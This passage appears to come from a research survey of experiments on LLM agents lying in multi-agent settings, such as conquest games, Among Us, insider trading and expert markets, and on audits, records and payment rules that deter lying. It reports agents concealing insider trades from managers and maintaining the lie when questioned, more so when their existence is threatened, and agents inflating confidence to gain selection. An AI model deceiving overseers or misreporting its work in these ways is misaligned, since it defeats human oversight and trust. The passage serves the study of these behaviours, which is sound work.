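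Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, varied whether agents had explicit permission to lie. Twenty agents, all running GPT-5 mini, built up industry and armies while drawing on a shared natural resource. In each turn they could declare whom, if anyone, they would attack in the next. Of these declarations, 44 percent turned out false when agents had no explicit permission to lie, and 65 percent when they did.

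Most false declarations were empty threats or named the wrong target. Permission to lie doubled the share that named one target before the agent attacked another, from 17 to 34 percent. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4 to 2 percent of cases. These figures probably overstate lying, because the researchers compared declarations only with later actions. For example, an agent that dropped its plan after its target had rearmed would count as a liar.

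Private observations matter more in *Among Us*, a game in which impostors secretly kill crewmates and the survivors meet to vote on whom to expel. An impostor knows where it was and what it did, but the other players may have only its own account of this. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 games played by agents based on Llama 3.2, a model much weaker than current ones. Another AI model classified what the agents said.

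Only 2.2 percent of the deceptive statements were outright falsehoods, while 91.2 percent were vague or evasive. Factual claims, such as denials and explanations, made up 1.7 percent of what impostors said and 0.5 percent of what crewmates said. Evasive statements were more common in games with more expulsions, but no kind of deception reliably predicted who won.

Vague statements are hard to check because little in them could turn out false. An impostor that says it was somewhere near a room can pass almost any comparison with the facts. The radio protocol avoids this problem by requiring every link to report a number. Similarly, language-model agents would have to fill in specific fields, such as a location and a time, before anyone could test their claims.

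### Follow-up questions as a test message

People who doubt a report often question its author. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated investment firm. An agent receives a tip about a secret merger, decides whether to trade on it and reports its reason to a manager. The manager then asks directly whether the agent knew about the merger in advance. No prompt tells the agent to use or hide the tip.

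The researchers compared single agents with teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and the third traded and wrote the report. They used seven open-weight models, all released by 2025, and varied the instructions and the pressure on the agents.

| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the reason in the report, out of those that traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
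| Kept up the false account when questioned, out of those that hid it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, out of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The teams lied more often than single agents, mainly because they made more improper trades. After such a trade, they hid the reason about as often as single agents did. The gap in lying was widest when the agents faced a threat to their existence. Teams then kept up a false account in 87 percent of all runs, compared with 36 percent for single agents.

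Questioning exposed only 3.5 percent of the single agents that had filed a false report, and 0.2 percent of the teams. The inspection condition from the previous section implies that a manager who questioned every agent would need a penalty of about 28 times the gain from lying to deter a single agent, and about 500 times the gain to deter a team.

The question works so poorly because, like a test message, it can't expose an underclaim. The trading agent claims to know less than it does, so it only has to answer "no". Questioning would work better against an agent that claims to have read a document it never opened, because the questioner could ask for a detail that only a reader would know.

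### Records that expose a false report

An energy-based check relies on a physical trace that the liar can't fully control. For software agents, the closest equivalent is a record of what they received, which the system's operator can often keep. In the drone experiment, the coordinator already had the true values, so drone 2 could have exposed the lies by sending back the list it received.

Drone 2 could also have compared the value in its cell with the reported one, if it had a sensor for this. In every round of the published run, it would have found a 1 instead of the reported 2. This comparison would reveal overclaims about the cells it visited, but not underclaims about the cells it avoided.

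*Colosseum* (2026) tested whether a shared, tamper-proof record of the truth would stop agents from believing adversaries' false claims about another agent's availability. Agents accepted the false claim in 8 of 40 runs without the record and in none when every agent was shown it. The adversaries sent about as many false messages with the record as without it, because it made their lies useless but added no penalty for lying.

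A record of what an agent did may not help if only the agent knows what was needed. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates markets in which GPT-5.1 agents act as experts, like mechanics or doctors. Only the expert knows whether a customer has a big or a small problem. A treatment that solves either problem costs the expert 6, and one that solves only the small problem costs 2. In one version of the market, customers can verify which treatment they received, but not which one they needed.

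In theory, this is enough. Suppose an expert charges 7 for the large treatment and 3 for the small one. It earns 1 either way, so it has no reason to lie about the diagnosis. If it charged 8 for the large treatment, it would earn 2 per customer by recommending that treatment to everyone. Customers who understand this should choose experts with equal profit margins.

The simulated customers focused mainly on low prices and ignored the margins. Over 16 rounds, markets with verifiable treatments did no better than unregulated ones, and experts kept trying to cheat. A liability rule, tested only in single-round markets, worked better. It forced experts to solve each customer's problem, so customers were willing to take part. But experts could still overcharge or sell the large treatment to someone who needed the small one.

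### Paying agents to report their confidence

An agent's confidence in its own work is also a private measurement. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six agents proposed answers to web searches, and the two that reported the highest confidence won a place. The researchers recorded each agent's confidence before telling it about this reward, then asked it to report its confidence.

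When offered a reward, the agents reported confidence 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they reported again without one. Of the agents eligible to gain a place by exaggerating, 95.8 percent did so. Some of the difference from the original figures was noise, since the unrewarded reports also differed from them, by 0.185 on average. However, none of the unrewarded reports crossed the cutoff for selection.

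A common way to encourage honest probabilities is to pay each agent a score of

1 − (r − y)²,

where r is its reported confidence and y is 1 if its answer proves relevant and 0 if not. An agent that cares only about this score does best to report its true belief. If it exaggerates by d, its expected score falls by d². But if winning a place is worth b, exaggeration pays whenever it secures a place and b is greater than d². For b = 0.09, an agent just below the cutoff can profitably exaggerate by anything up to 0.3. Even with this score, 51.6 percent of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

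Zhou and colleagues therefore deduct the value of a place from the winner's payment, which leaves only the score. A second version adds the audited value of the agent's answer and charges the agent for displacing others, as in a VCG payment. In this experiment, the agents could consult a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report but didn't recommend one.

| Payment | Average distance from the original confidence | Crossed the cutoff |
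|---|---|---|
| Score, with the winner keeping the value of its place | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Score, with that value deducted | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| The same, plus the audited value and charge | 0.014 | 0.8% |

This is the clearest evidence that a check combined with payments can make language-model agents report honestly. It also shows that a badly designed rule can work less well when agents calculate better. Under the plain score, 75.3 percent of eligible agents crossed the cutoff with the tool, compared with 51.6 percent without it.

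The scheme depends on knowing how much a place is worth to the agents. In simulations with a 5 percent error in this value, the scheme selected the right agents only 46.5 percent of the time with the extra charge and about 15 percent without it. The agents' original confidence may also differ from what they actually believe, if models have such beliefs at all.

Somebody also has to check whether each answer was relevant. Zhou and colleagues show that auditing a random sample of answers preserves the average incentive if the payment for each audited answer rises to compensate. A system that audits a tenth of the answers pays ten times the usual amount for each one it audits. The variance of the payments is then 15 to 30 times what it is under full auditing.

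### Choosing which reports to audit

In that scheme, the probability of an audit doesn't depend on the report. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies models that report how much various factors influenced their answers. Models distorted their reports more when the chance of an audit depended on what they reported, and more often left out factors that had influenced them. The effect was strong when the prompt spelled out the incentives, but weaker when models had to respond to feedback over several rounds.

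The exam rule of Meir and colleagues can check high scores more often because students who underclaim to avoid a retest also get a lower grade. A model that reports no influence avoids the audit without a comparable loss, so every report needs some minimum chance of an audit.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, added both random audits and a penalty. A trader based on GPT-4.1 proposes a trade and reports its purpose and risk, which it alone knows. A risk manager based on the same model audits some of these claims and decides whether to approve the trade. The condition for honesty is the earlier inspection condition with the cost of writing the report added. If the gain and the penalty are both 10, for example, and a convincing lie costs 2 more to write than the truth, audits have to catch only 40 percent of lies instead of half. (The published formula has the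 two writing costs the wrong way round.)

The manager approved few bad trades at any audit rate, and approved far more good trades when the trader submitted specific claims. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that audits deter lying, but the experiment better supports the value of specific claims. All the borderline trades it focuses on were within the rules, so the trader had nothing to hide in them. It is also hard to tell how much the audits contributed, because few bad trades got through whatever the audit rate.

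### Whether punishment works on language models

None of these experiments reproduces the full radio protocol, in which agents check one another's measurements and stop cooperating with a liar. Shi and colleagues leave penalties for broken announcements to future work. Some of the other studies let agents remember past behaviour, which is a milder punishment.

When agents in the game of industry and armies were shown how truthful their neighbours had been, they made false declarations about as often overall, but attacked even less often after promising peace. In the markets for expert services, letting customers recognise experts who had cheated them had small and inconsistent effects. Theory predicts little effect there for selfish experts, because everyone knows that the market ends after 16 rounds. An expert has no reputation to protect in the last round, so customers expect it to cheat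 then, however it behaved before. It therefore has no reason to protect its reputation in round 15 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Punishment also has to fall on the agent that lied. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents exchange pieces of information and can falsify the values they send, but the recipient bears the penalty for using a false value and the sender loses nothing. A language-model agent can also escape punishment if its operator shuts it down after one task and starts a fresh copy for the next. The operator would then have to bear the loss, or other agents would have to attach the agent's record to the operator instead of the copy.

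Even if an agent persists, the loss may not matter to it. A radio link's owner wants a higher data rate, but a language model pursues a score largely because its instructions or training lead it to. In the single-round expert markets, GPT-5.1 agents with default or self-interested instructions tried to cheat, while instructions to value equality or overall efficiency nearly eliminated dishonesty. An operator who benefits from cheating would have no reason to give such instructions.

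Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards over many attempts, offers a more direct way to penalize lying. *Strategy Masking* (2025) trains agents to play Coup, a card game in which players can claim cards they don't hold and are penalized only if another player challenges the claim. That check is part of the game, while the paper's method for suppressing lies acts on the agent by separating its reward into parts so that designers can control the part connected with lying.

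Training can also reduce lying without penalizing each false report. Onyame and colleagues first trained their models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. They then had each model write its own answers while a small model trained for honesty guided its choice of words. The share of runs in which teams kept up a false account fell from 62 to 30 percent after the first stage and to 15 percent after the second. When the agents' existence was threatened, the share was still 28 percent.
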